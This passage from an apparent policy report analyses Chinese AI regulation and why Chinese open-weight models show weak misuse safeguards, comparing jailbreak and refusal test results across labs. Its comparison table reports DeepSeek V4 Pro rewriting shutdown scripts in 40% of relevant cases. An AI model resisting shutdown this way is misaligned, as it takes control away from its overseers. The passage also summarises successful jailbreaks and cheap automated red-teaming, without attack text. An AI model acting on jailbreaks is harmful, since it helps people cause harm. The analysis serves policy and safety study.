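A model can meet these pass marks despite serious failures. Only 20 of the 2,000 questions have to cover the risk of endangering someone's physical or mental health, which is where a developer might put questions about poisons. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 20 would lose one percentage point.

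The rules also set no pass mark for resisting jailbreaks. GB/T 45654 requires providers to monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks, but an assessor checks this by reading the provider's documents and logs. A developer could pass this check with a monitoring system that misses most jailbreaks.

Frank found that Alibaba's models came to refuse fewer political questions while their answers became more slanted. The limit on refusals helps explain this change. A compliant model has to answer nearly all of the set questions about China's political system and history, and its answers must not harm the national image. The easiest way to do both is to give a fluent answer that follows the official line.

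The 90% pass mark applies to what the model itself produces, before any other processing, which may explain why political filtering turns up in downloaded weights. A filter that catches bad answers before they reach the user doesn't help the developer pass, so the developer has to train the model to answer acceptably. It could train a separate version for release abroad, but using the same one is cheaper.

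### One chatbot's path through filing

Suppose an invented start-up in Chengdu has trained its own model and wants to offer the public a chatbot in Chinese and English.

The start-up first checks its training data. It may not use a website if more than 5% of a sample from that site contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. It then checks at least 4,000 pieces of the collected data by hand, of which 96% must be clean, and at least 10% of all the data with software, of which 98% must be clean.

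Next, the start-up writes its own test questions. GB/T 45654 requires the questions to cover both languages because the chatbot supports both. TC260-003, the earlier standard, did not require this. If developers follow the new standard, the gap between political filtering in Chinese and in English should narrow in models released since late 2025.

Suppose 930 of 1,000 answers (93%) contain none of the listed risks, and the model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%). It passes both tests. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), which is over the limit, so the start-up has to make the model less cautious and test it again.

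The start-up may do all this testing itself or hire an outside firm. If it does the testing itself, TC260-003 requires three signatures on the report, from the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. The report has to give a result and evidence for every provision. A company that misses a requirement can explain what it has done and how it plans to comply.

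The application then goes through a provincial review and a national one, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast. The podcast's host spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and spoke to researchers and company leaders on condition of anonymity. Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams audited companies and focused strongly on how models answered politically sensitive questions. This focus matters more than the published pass marks, because a start-up will put its effort where it expects the inspectors to look. Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

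After approval, the start-up must update its keywords weekly and its questions monthly, employ people to monitor the service, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. It also has to repeat its safety assessment after important updates to the model. It never has to show that the chatbot will refuse to write malware.

### Services in China and weights abroad

The Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering such services. A developer can therefore train a model and publish its weights without coming under the Measures, as long as it doesn't run a public service in China.

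The Measures apply when someone provides a model as a service to the public in mainland China. When a student in Chengdu opens the developer's app, all the duties apply. A company in Berlin might pay to use the same model through the developer's API. The Measures count an API as a service, but they do not apply here because the company's customers are outside mainland China. If a programmer in Berlin downloads the weights, there is no service provider. But if a Chinese company downloaded the same weights and built a public chatbot for users in Chengdu, it would become the provider and would have to file.

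Chinese regulation applies to the service partly because officials see the business offering a model as the main source of risk, and partly because they can control that business. The podcast's host observed that officials and researchers seemed comfortable with open weights because they believed the state could still pressure cloud providers or delist a model. However, neither China nor any other foreign government could recall a copy of the weights held in Berlin.

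This makes the law of limited use in interpreting the tests. CAISI ran most of the Chinese models from downloaded weights, which the Measures do not cover. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's API, and whether the Measures apply there depends on which customers the service is for. A Chinese regulator might conclude that neither result shows a broken rule.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent work on severe risks has produced guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding law after its generative AI rules and has instead exerted influence through TC260's annual frameworks. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the only countermeasure it proposed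 was better assessment of how security flaws spread from open-source models.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. This version also adds a framework for managing the risks of agents and has guidelines for model developers as well as service operators. It does not compel Chinese developers to act, but they can no longer plausibly say that their government has ignored these dangers.

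In March 2026, the standards committee, TC260, also set up an AI safety working group chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The group's priorities for the year include agents and guardrails. By May it was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). These could eventually set pass marks for misuse protection, which has none now.

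Some of the new rules are binding. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes two from April 2026. One requires providers of AI companions to intervene when a user is in danger, such as when they mention suicide. The other requires companies, universities and research institutes to have ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin, with a further expert review for certain high-risk projects. The second rule is an exception to the focus on services because it applies during research. Its effect will depend on standards that official bodies have yet to write.

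A draft cybercrime law would come closer to addressing the weaknesses that foreign testers found. According to Cognitive Revolution, it would require monitoring for the bulk generation of malicious code. This might catch a customer who uses a hosted model to mass-produce malware, but it is hard to see how anyone could monitor a model running on a private computer outside China.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies that would cover deploying models overseas but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported. While the final list is pending, developers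 must register certain exports in advance. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

These controls reverse the older pattern because they cover the weights and not the service. But their main purpose seems to be keeping valuable technology from rivals rather than protecting foreigners against criminals. A weak model with no safeguards might pass easily, while a well-protected model that was very good at finding vulnerabilities might not.

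China still has no general rules for open-weight models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue in a paper summarised by AI Safety in China that the country lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track their spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre. The government may introduce "tiered governance" of open weights, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. A comprehensive AI law could do the same, but two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against passing one for now.

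### What a developer that did the minimum would release

A developer that did everything the rules required by mid-2026 and nothing more would train its model to follow the official line and to refuse the most extreme political and discriminatory requests. The model would probably refuse most ordinary harmful requests too, since the rules list violence, obscenity and invasions of privacy. The developer would put keyword filters around its service in China. It would have no legal reason to test common jailbreaks or to train the model to refuse questions about pathogens, and it would not need to add anything before publishing the weights.

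| Behaviour | Prediction from minimal compliance | Test findings | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political answers | Slanted answers and some refusals, in the weights as well as the service | Most Chinese models filter, and Alibaba's newer ones slant more and refuse less, but MiniMax's model showed no extra censorship of questions about China | Good overall, but the law doesn't explain the differences between developers |
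| Openly harmful requests, asked directly | Mostly refused | DeepSeek-V3.2 refused over 99% and V3.2-Speciale about 88% | Good |
| Jailbreaks | Little resistance | DeepSeek's R1-0528 and V4 Pro gave way almost every time, while Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 resisted nearly all attacks in the Beijing researchers' tests | Good for DeepSeek, poor for the other two |
| Malicious cyber requests | Few trained refusals | GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a stated malicious purpose, even under public jailbreaks, but never refused to write exploits | Mixed |
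| Sensitive biology questions | Few trained refusals | GLM-5.2 answered more than American models with filters, but fewer than other Chinese models | Mixed |
| Filters on the developer's service | Strict in China on the listed risks, optional abroad | Moonshot's filter blocked even harmless prompts, while DeepSeek's API let a known jailbreak through | Uncertain, since the duties cover only mainland services |
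| Accepting shutdown | No particular training | V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails | Good, but some American models resist shutdown too |

The idea that developers do only what the rules require fits DeepSeek's results better than Z.ai's or Moonshot's. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refuses malicious cyber requests, which goes beyond anything in GB/T 45654. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 far more resistant to attack than K2, although no rule set a pass mark for jailbreaks. China Media Project noted that DeepSeek's own technical papers put its model's jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models, including Alibaba's. These companies all face the same national rules, so the rules cannot explain why one protects its models better than another.

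Even if DeepSeek's safeguards closely match the legal requirements, a company that does only what the law requires would seem to have very little safety culture. The law explains why political filtering is present, but it can explain why protection against misuse is missing only if complying somehow kept the developer from doing more or led it to believe that doing more was not its job.

### Why a heavily regulated industry lags on misuse

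China Media Project asked why China, a country so fixated on regulating AI, trails a country with little or no AI regulation on such a basic safety issue. Its answer is that China puts national development first. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI put international standing ahead of security and economic growth, and open-source AI has been part of national strategy since 2021. Stronger protection would probably make models less accessible, which conflicts with that strategy. China Media Project also points out that local governments have often ignored environmental and safety rules when they had growth targets to meet.

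Developers have hardly any binding rules on misuse to ignore, so the history of ignored rules is not a close parallel. The argument about priorities is more convincing, since it could explain why those rules were never written. Framework 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". But in 2023 the government held up chatbot launches for about six months while officials wrote standards, according to Cognitive Revolution, even though Chinese companies were behind OpenAI. Beijing was evidently willing to slow its industry down to control political content. It had not yet shown the same willingness to prevent misuse, although the proposed export controls suggest that it is more willing to restrict open release than China Media Project believed.

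This explains the regulators' choices better than the developers'. A developer might not do more than the rules require partly because compliance occupies the staff who would do the extra work. Companies deal with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily, according to the podcast notes. Failing the political test can keep a product off the market, whereas a jailbreak discovered in California carries no penalty under Chinese law. It therefore makes sense for a small company to assign its few safety staff to passing the political test.

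The burden was probably heaviest in 2023 and 2024, when companies were building their first keyword libraries and question banks, but much of that work can be reused. A developer that already writes refusal questions, trains its models on them and checks the results with a classifier could add a few hundred questions about malware and pathogens with fairly little extra work. The burden could reasonably keep a developer from building an elaborate defence, but it is a poor excuse for leaving a publicly known jailbreak unblocked.

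Another possible reason is deference. The podcast's host guesses that Chinese companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. Singer and Sheehan similarly suggest that developers may have become more hesitant to depart from the party's norms on their own. Deference could explain the lack of safety policies, which publicly state where the limits should be. It explains the lack of refusals less well, because quietly training a model not to help with nerve agents would hardly challenge the party.

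Developers had also received some official encouragement to do this, though without a deadline or a penalty. The clause in TC260-003 on malware and weapons dates from February 2024, almost a year before DeepSeek released R1. AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank later tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, so deference to the authorities is a better explanation for how little developers did about shutdown resistance.

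The American comparison weakens both excuses. OpenAI and Anthropic built their stronger safeguards largely before any law required them to, so developers don't need a legal mandate to protect against misuse, though these two had advantages, including more money and no political filing to complete. Not every American developer did the same. Cognitive Revolution argues that most of the reported gap between the two countries would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits FAR.AI's finding that Grok and Gemini were easy to break. In both countries, the strength of safeguards depends on the company when the law requires little.

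The new Chinese rules will make voluntary effort harder to recognise. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability in October 2026, the same month the government proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious code. Training a model takes longer than a few weeks, so Moonshot probably began the work before the proposal came out, but a company in close contact with officials may have known what was coming. Improvements that developers made before 2026, or that go well beyond the new rules, are better evidence of what they would do unprompted.

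## Judging how much money, chips and staff explain

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, several Chinese developers explained weak safeguards by arguing that a lab short of computing power is more likely to cut corners. They also argued that the United States would let them have more chips if it really cared about safety. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) recorded these conversations in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

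Safeguards take researchers, computing power and time, so firms that lack these may cut safety first. People who want chips have an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is plausible and can be tested. If it is right, the missing safeguards should mostly be the ones that need the most resources, and developers with more resources should protect their models better. A developer whose resources haven't changed should also not release one well-protected model and one badly protected one.

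### What safeguards cost

Safety testing can delay a release. In August 2026 Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 to subscribers of its coding products but planned about two weeks of safety testing before releasing the weights. Julia Chen, who has worked mostly in China's AI sector according to Roots of Progress' *Julia Chen*, described the plan in Inferential Gap's *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (2026). The delay probably cost Z.ai little money, since it could sell access in the meantime. Moonshot had waited 11 days before publishing Kimi K3's weights, apparently for technical reasons.

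Refusal training mainly takes skilled labour. Staff have to write or collect harmful requests and good responses to them, train the model on these, and check that it hasn't started refusing harmless requests. The amount of work is roughly the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so it is a bigger burden for a small company.

Basic red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, can be very cheap. Cisco's automated attack on R1 cost less than $50, and FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 for $58. Fixing weaknesses may cost far more, but a developer can at least find them for almost nothing, and it doesn't have to write all the tests itself. Tong and colleagues put their benchmark online, and Shanghai AI Lab's OpenCompass framework covers hundreds of other benchmarks.

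Classifiers are different because they run on every query, so they need more computing power as use grows. The best recent figure is from Chen's Inferential Gap, which reports that OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that applies the company's safety policies while its products are running, has used up to 16% of the total computing power for some launches. A company that used 16% of its chips this way would have 84% left for customers, so it would need about 19% more chips to serve as many customers as before. That would hurt Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity. However, 16% is the top of OpenAI's range, and a simple filter for a known jailbreak needs much less computing power than a model that reasons about each request.

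### The shortages at Chinese developers

Chinese labs are short of chips, though Graylin called the scarcity "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best international ones. The labs therefore still train their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware, which they reach through partners abroad, and their engineers lose time adapting models to domestic chips. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited most of the leading labs in spring 2026, reported in Interconnects that all of them wanted more Nvidia chips.

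Staff are less scarce, though many are inexperienced. Lambert found that a large share of the core contributors at every lab were students, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships. He thought the students were excellent at building models, and saw no shortage of them. The labs probably lack people who have spent years defending a product against attackers. Chen points out that philanthropists and campaigners helped create a supply of safety specialists in the United States and Britain, and that China has no equivalent. Good training data is also harder to buy in China. ByteDance and Alibaba can afford their own labelling teams, but researchers at other labs often have to build the data themselves.

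The shortage of specialists is easing. Chinese researchers published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Cognitive Revolution. Companies that already rely on students could recruit from the universities producing this work.

Money is the constraint that has changed most, and at Z.ai it has changed quickly. CAISI reports that the company's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. By March 2026, its platform for selling access to models was earning 1.7 billion yuan a year (about $250 million), according to 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in June, nearly 200 times as much as the platform's.

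Yet by mid-July the stock market valued Z.ai at $65 billion by CAISI's figure, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. Five days earlier, *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布* (可杨, 2026) had put the value at HK$731 billion, or about $94 billion. Z.ai can't pay researchers with its market value, but it can sell new shares, and in July it raised around $4 billion that way, equal to 38 years of revenue at the 2025 rate. Its founder, Tang Jie, then promised resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan (about $1.5 billion), for research into how models work internally. He has only promised this money so far, and the research would not directly make a model refuse anything. Still, a company that can promise $1.5 billion can afford refusal training. Lack of money may therefore excuse weaknesses in the models Z.ai built in 2025, but not in models it starts now.

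Other start-ups have done less well. MiniMax, also listed in Hong Kong, was worth about a ninth as much as Z.ai, according to the same report.

Competition makes the shortages of money, chips and staff worse. Chen argues that labs behind the frontier have more reason to spend on capability than on safety. Graylin adds that Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the labs depend increasingly on sales abroad, where they compete with American products.

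### Comparing models of equal ability

Testers often compare a new Chinese model with the newest American ones, which are usually more capable. This can be unfair, because weaker models need less protection and companies learn about safeguards as their models improve. Comparing the Chinese model with an equally capable American model, even an older one, avoids this problem.

CAISI finds these matches with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty, δ. It assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities that best fit all the results and converts them to a points scale, on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task.

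On this scale, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task four times out of five, V4 Pro should solve it about one time in four. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so GPT-5 is the fairer comparison.

American models answered an average of 8% of malicious requests in CAISI's September 2025 jailbreak test. If that average covered all four American models, GPT-5 answered at most 32%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro complied with at least 98% when FAR.AI attacked it, so on that assumption the gap between these two models of similar capability is at least threefold. The comparison is rough, because FAR.AI chose stronger attacks than CAISI did and GPT-5 may have had filters. But one of the attacks that worked on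 V4 Pro was already public, and DeepSeek had eight more months than OpenAI to prepare.

DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only about two months old. If those results are accurate, the capability lag is smaller and even less of an excuse.

GLM-5.2 allows a closer comparison because CAISI ran the same safeguard tests on it and on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier and has similar cyber capabilities. Across CAISI's two evaluations, the two models also scored about the same in science, though not in software engineering.

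| CAISI benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 91% |
| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 75% | 72% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 42% | 60% |

The two models know about the same amount of science, so a capability lag can't explain why GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often. The difference could come from Anthropic's filters, which CAISI left on.

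Comparing models of similar capability also does not equalise their developers' budgets. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it was far richer than Z.ai. To match Z.ai's 2025 revenue, the comparison would have to use Anthropic in January 2024, when its annualised revenue was slightly lower, at $87 million, according to 36氪. Anthropic had already published a policy tying its safeguards to its models' capabilities, so low revenue does not rule out serious safety work. But investors had also promised Anthropic billions of dollars, so its revenue understated what it could spend, as Z.ai's does now.

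### Where resources hardly differ

Comparing DeepSeek's two versions of V3.2 is close to a controlled experiment, because an overall shortage of money, chips or staff would have affected both. Such a shortage therefore can't explain why attacks succeeded so much more often against V3.2-Speciale than against the ordinary version.

A technical trade-off might explain it. Tong and colleagues argue that when architecture and size are fixed, pursuing extreme reasoning ability often "inevitably" leaves less room for safety. If so, protecting Speciale would have reduced the performance DeepSeek built it for. But "inevitably" seems too strong, since the same study found Google's newer Gemini models much more resistant to attack than Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek may instead have given Speciale less safety training. It could presumably have reused the material it had prepared for V3.2, which would have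 been much cheaper than starting again.

Comparisons between rich companies and start-ups fit the resource explanation less well. In the Beijing researchers' tests, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 resisted attacks better than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, although Lambert found that other labs expect Alibaba and ByteDance to win large parts of the market because of their resources. Z.ai had not yet listed its shares when it released GLM-4.7. A large group's AI team may have less to spend than the group's wealth suggests, because it probably competes with cloud customers for chips. Even so, the order is the reverse of what the resource explanation predicts. Wealth does not seem to have made companies publish more either, since nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, released safety results for only 3.6% of their models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms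 only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

The same is true in America. Google is much richer than Anthropic, but FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply and failed to break Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, and Elon Musk's xAI, which has plenty of chips.

Money may still be necessary for the best protection. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose models FAR.AI failed to break, have enormous budgets that no Chinese start-up could have matched in 2025. A lack of money could therefore reasonably explain why no Chinese model resists determined attackers as well as Claude does, but it poorly explains why a model fails against a jailbreak that anyone can find on social media.

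It is too early to say whether the new money has helped. DeepSeek took outside investment in June 2026, and Concordia AI found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April one, as the resource explanation would predict. But FAR.AI's embarrassing results had come out in May, so criticism could also explain the improvement. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still easy to jailbreak, though it came out after the company's value had soared. Anthropic reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards (Ahmed 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the model came out only about a month after the share sale, so Z.ai had little time to spend the proceeds on it.

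### When a budget is a choice

A more basic objection to the resource explanation is that developers choose how to use scarce chips. A developer may decide to use its next thousand chips to train a new model rather than test the current one for safety, and repeated decisions of this kind are a large part of what safety culture means. On this view, developers who say they couldn't afford safety testing usually gave something else higher priority.

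The objection is right about how a company divides its budget but not about the budget's size. Suppose one lab has 1,000 chips, another has 10,000, and each gives 5% to safety. Their priorities are the same, but the second lab has 500 chips for safety and the first has 50, so the second lab's models will probably be better protected. A third lab that has 10,000 chips and gives only 50 to safety may protect its models no better than the first does, but its priorities are worse. The share given to safety is therefore better evidence of culture than the amount. Even the share can mislead, because refusal training costs a small lab nearly as much as a large one, so the small lab has to spend a larger share of its budget to do equally well.

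This distinction weakens the argument that developers made in Shanghai, which assumes that extra chips would go to safety. Graylin also found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. Chen thinks a lab that is behind and doubts the catastrophic risks will naturally put its computing power into capability. A lab with those priorities would probably use most of any new chips for its next model. Chen is right that critics of Chinese safety practices seldom admit that export controls make safety work harder, but relaxing the controls would not by itself change the labs' priorities.

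Outsiders rarely know what share of its chips or staff a lab gives to safety, so they have to infer its priorities from what it does. One way is to consider how much a missing safeguard would cost. A start-up may be unable to afford a reasoning monitor on every query, but DeepSeek left a published jailbreak working on its own API for V4 Pro when blocking it would have cost very little. Another way is to compare companies with similarly limited funds. Moonshot made K2.5 far more resistant to ordinary jailbreaks than K2 when investors still valued the company at only a few billion dollars, so a start-up could afford that protection.

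Offering labs free or cheap help would also test whether cost limits their safety work. Chen suggests that foreigners offer Chinese labs ready-made safety tools, cheap advice and help with red-teaming. Chen cites research by Jeffrey Ding and Dennis Li, which found that foreign companies had helped Chinese nuclear and aviation firms improve their safety. If a lab accepted such help and its safeguards improved, cost would probably have been an obstacle. A refusal would be harder to interpret. Z.ai has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since 2025, so either side might avoid working together for legal reasons.

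A lab that lacks the resources to protect a model can still delay publishing its weights. Waiting takes no researchers and hardly any computing power, though it has a downside for a company that relies on others to serve its models. DeepSeek could have withheld V4 Pro's weights until the model resisted the public jailbreak. Publishing them anyway is evidence about the company's priorities, unless it saw little danger in what a jailbroken V4 Pro would write.

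## Allowing for different ideas of what counts as harm

DeepSeek may have released V4 Pro with a known jailbreak still working because its idea of harm differed from its foreign testers'. A developer and a tester may disagree about values, such as whether an outcome is bad, or about facts, as when both think the outcome is bad but only the tester expects a chatbot to help cause it. Evidence can show that an expectation about a chatbot's effects was wrong, and a developer that ignores that evidence can't explain this by a difference in values.

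### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety, which English speakers tend to use for protection from accidents, or security, which they tend to use for protection from enemies. It can cover protecting a network from hackers, a patient from bad medical advice and the Communist Party from criticism. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, notes that Chinese AI policy documents switch between the two English translations, not always very logically.

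Chinese regulators' most detailed AI rules cover content security, which means keeping prohibited content out of a service's output, partly to maintain social stability. The Chinese standard quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) puts content that "damages national unity and/or social stability" in the same category as content that promotes terrorism. China Media Project found sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to the standard, that treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and public artwork as possible extremism.

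American misuse tests mostly concern what someone could do with an answer, such as break into a computer. Under content security, an answer can be harmful simply because people read it. When China Media Project asked Z.ai's GLM-4.5 about democratisation in Taiwan, the answer was that no such process existed. A Chinese assessor could count that answer as safe, while CAISI would flag it as a party talking point. China Media Project goes further and argues that political control of information is itself one of the catastrophic risks of AI.

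"Loss of control" also has several meanings. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s, Chinese officials used "controllable" for a vague idea of state control over the technology. Since the early 2020s they have also written explicitly about humans losing control of AI, and they now sometimes use such language for industrial systems going wrong. A promise of controllable AI in a Chinese document may therefore have nothing to do with models that resist being shut down.

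### Three lists of dangers

HarmBench, the public test set that Cisco used on DeepSeek R1, reflects mainly Western ideas of misuse. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with 45 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies in several countries. HarmBench covered 12 of them and put unusual emphasis on catastrophic risks.

Chinese researchers have built test sets from their government's list of risks. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CNSafe, a set of 3,100 questions on the 31 risks in TC260-003, the 2024 standard for generative AI services. CAISI keeps some of its questions private, but its published results show which subjects it tests.

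| Test set | What it includes | What it omits | What it weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 requests in seven groups, including cybercrime, misinformation and copyright | Discrimination, disrupting social order, discouraging people from voting | Catastrophic risks, more than other public sets do |
| CAISI's sets | Malicious cyber requests, exploit writing, sensitive biology, agent hijacking, and party narratives as a separate test | Discrimination, obscenity and social order don't appear in its published results | Its 2026 safeguard results report each subject separately |
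| CNSafe | Political content, discrimination, commercial violations, and rights such as privacy | Malware, and biological and chemical weapons | Core socialist values and discrimination, which make up 17 of the 31 risks |

A developer could work hard on everything in CNSafe and get no credit for it from CAISI. Alibaba's Qwen-Max, for example, gave unsafe answers to only 3.9% of CNSafe's questions on discrimination, but an American report on misuse would not include this result. American results can therefore understate Chinese developers' total safety effort.

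The lists still have much in common. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) found that "disrupting social order" appeared only in Chinese regulations and Chinese companies' policies, while bans on discouraging voting were closer to American and European approaches. But Chinese, American and European rules all covered privacy violations, discrimination and criminal activity. Every company policy in the study, including those of DeepSeek and Baidu, prohibited criminal uses.

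Western lists also differ from each other. Zeng and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused more than 90% of requests in most of the categories that Anthropic prohibits. The same models refused only about 71% of requests across the 11 categories that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk or unacceptable, partly because they usually gave advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law. Many users would call that advice helpful.

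#### Harmful to read or harmful to use

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of content-based harm. Most of them work for the Chinese companies SparkShield and iFLYTEK. They asked models to translate a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers. They marked one model's accurate translation unsafe because it passed on the harmful message without a warning. A tester looking for dangerous assistance would probably mark it safe, because the translation would help nobody commit a crime.

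Yang and colleagues also recorded which unsafe answers would help someone who wanted to act on them, and this changed which subjects looked worst. Under attack, the four Chinese models they tested gave unsafe answers about illegal activities 18.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the seven subjects. But illegal activities had the highest rate of practically useful unsafe answers, at 13.3%. Violence and terrorism had a higher rate of unsafe answers (20.9%) but a lower rate of practically useful ones (7.7%). Which of these two subjects is more worrying therefore depends on whether the concern is what people read or what they do.

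*Pluralis v0.1* (2026) tries to deal with this problem by scoring each answer separately for safety and cultural appropriateness. The separation isn't perfect, because the safety score also depends on local law, such as Singapore's restrictions on importing e-cigarettes. But separate scores still let a reader see whether a model gave dangerous help or broke a local taboo.

### The same answers in a different order

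Ying and colleagues' results show how much the choice of list can matter. They gave CNSafe to five Chinese models besides DeepSeek's and reported the share of unsafe answers in each category. A tester who cares only about core socialist values and another who cares only about discrimination can use the same set of answers but count different ones. The last column gives all four scored categories equal weight.

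| Model | Core socialist values | Discrimination | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | 2.0% | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| Moonshot-v1-8k (Moonshot) | 2.5% | 14.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 7.9% | 26.3% | 18.9% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 21.8% | 36.2% | 26.6% |

The first tester ranks Moonshot's model above Qwen-Max, and the second ranks it well below. A third tester might combine the two categories, giving core values a weight of *w* and discrimination the rest. Moonshot's model then comes out ahead only if

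2.5*w* + 14.3(1 − *w*) < 3.8*w* + 3.9(1 − *w*),

which means that *w* must be more than about 0.89. Moonshot's model wins only if core values count for almost everything. Even its lead there could be luck, because 1.3 percentage points is about ten answers if the questions are spread evenly over the 31 risks. Qwen-Max may also have had some help, since one of the two AI judges was a Qwen model.

Doubao and QwQ-32B come fourth and fifth in every column. Changing the list reorders models that are close together, but it doesn't move the weak ones up. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found the same when it scored one set of HarmBench answers using 12 differently worded sets of instructions to the judge. On average, two sets of instructions put about 14 of the 15 possible pairs of the six models in the same order. The GLM, Kimi, Claude Sonnet and GPT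 models sometimes swapped places, but DeepSeek's model almost always came last and MiniMax's first.

The results of two Chinese tests conflict more sharply on how Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 compare. In the Beijing researchers' test, Kimi resisted attacks far better than DeepSeek did. Yang and colleagues found that Kimi gave unsafe answers in 30% of cases under attack and DeepSeek in 25%. The attacks they chose are a more likely cause of the conflict than their broad definition of harm, which includes the smoking translation, because Kimi still did worse when they counted only the practically useful unsafe answers, at 18.6% against 13.7%. They used 21 kinds of attack, all aimed at Chinese-language safeguards, and switched off the models' reasoning.

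#### DeepSeek on China's own list

DeepSeek's models also did poorly on a Chinese list of harms, so different ideas of harm do not seem to explain their poor results abroad. On CNSafe's questions about core socialist values, R1 gave unsafe answers 14.8% of the time in Chinese and 59.5% of the time in English. Under jailbreaks, DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time in many categories. Ying and colleagues suggested that safety was neglected in DeepSeek's cheap training method, but they did not test this.

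R1's much better results in Chinese suggest that DeepSeek concentrated on what its regulator would check, rather than carefully protecting its models against a different set of dangers. But these models date from early 2025, and DeepSeek's later models may do better on the same questions.

### Worst cases and services

American testers usually assess an open-weight model by asking what the most dangerous person who downloads it could do. Many people in Chinese AI ask what businesses will build with it. The host of Cognitive Revolution heard this view several times in China and thought each side was partly right.

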